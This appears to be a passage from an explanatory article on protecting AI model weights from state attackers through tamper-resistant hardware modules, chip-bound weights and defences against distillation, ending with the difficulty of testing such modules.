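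The module resembles the IBM 4758, but enclosing a full AI processor this way is substantially harder than enclosing the simpler circuits in a bank's security module. The main American standard for those modules, FIPS 140-3, was not designed for attacks by states. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that tamper resistance able to withstand a state would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they think a complete module is several years away. According to SecurityWeek, RAND thought in 2024 that the necessary measures, including hardware that decrypted weights can never leave, could take five years.

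*Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes two other ways to tie weights to hardware. One uses tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint, so that the weights work properly only on one chip. The other builds the weights permanently into the chip's transistors. This would prevent copying by software, but it seems a poor defence against a state. A laboratory could try to read the weights by photographing the chip's layers, and tamper response could not erase them first.

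Even a perfect enclosure would not stop a state from distilling the model, which means asking it many questions and training another model to imitate its answers. Bond and Clayton exploited a similar weakness in the 4758 when they extracted its keys with valid commands. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only the most likely words instead of full probabilities, hiding the model's reasoning, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. They consider the problem unsolved for many uses. Suspicious patterns could be harder to spot when a government has paid for unlimited use, because it has an innocent reason to ask many questions.

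Testing the module would also be difficult. Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial team can fully imitate the best-resourced states. A developer could measure how long the module resists university researchers or a hired laboratory, but it would have to guess B for the attacker it was most worried about.
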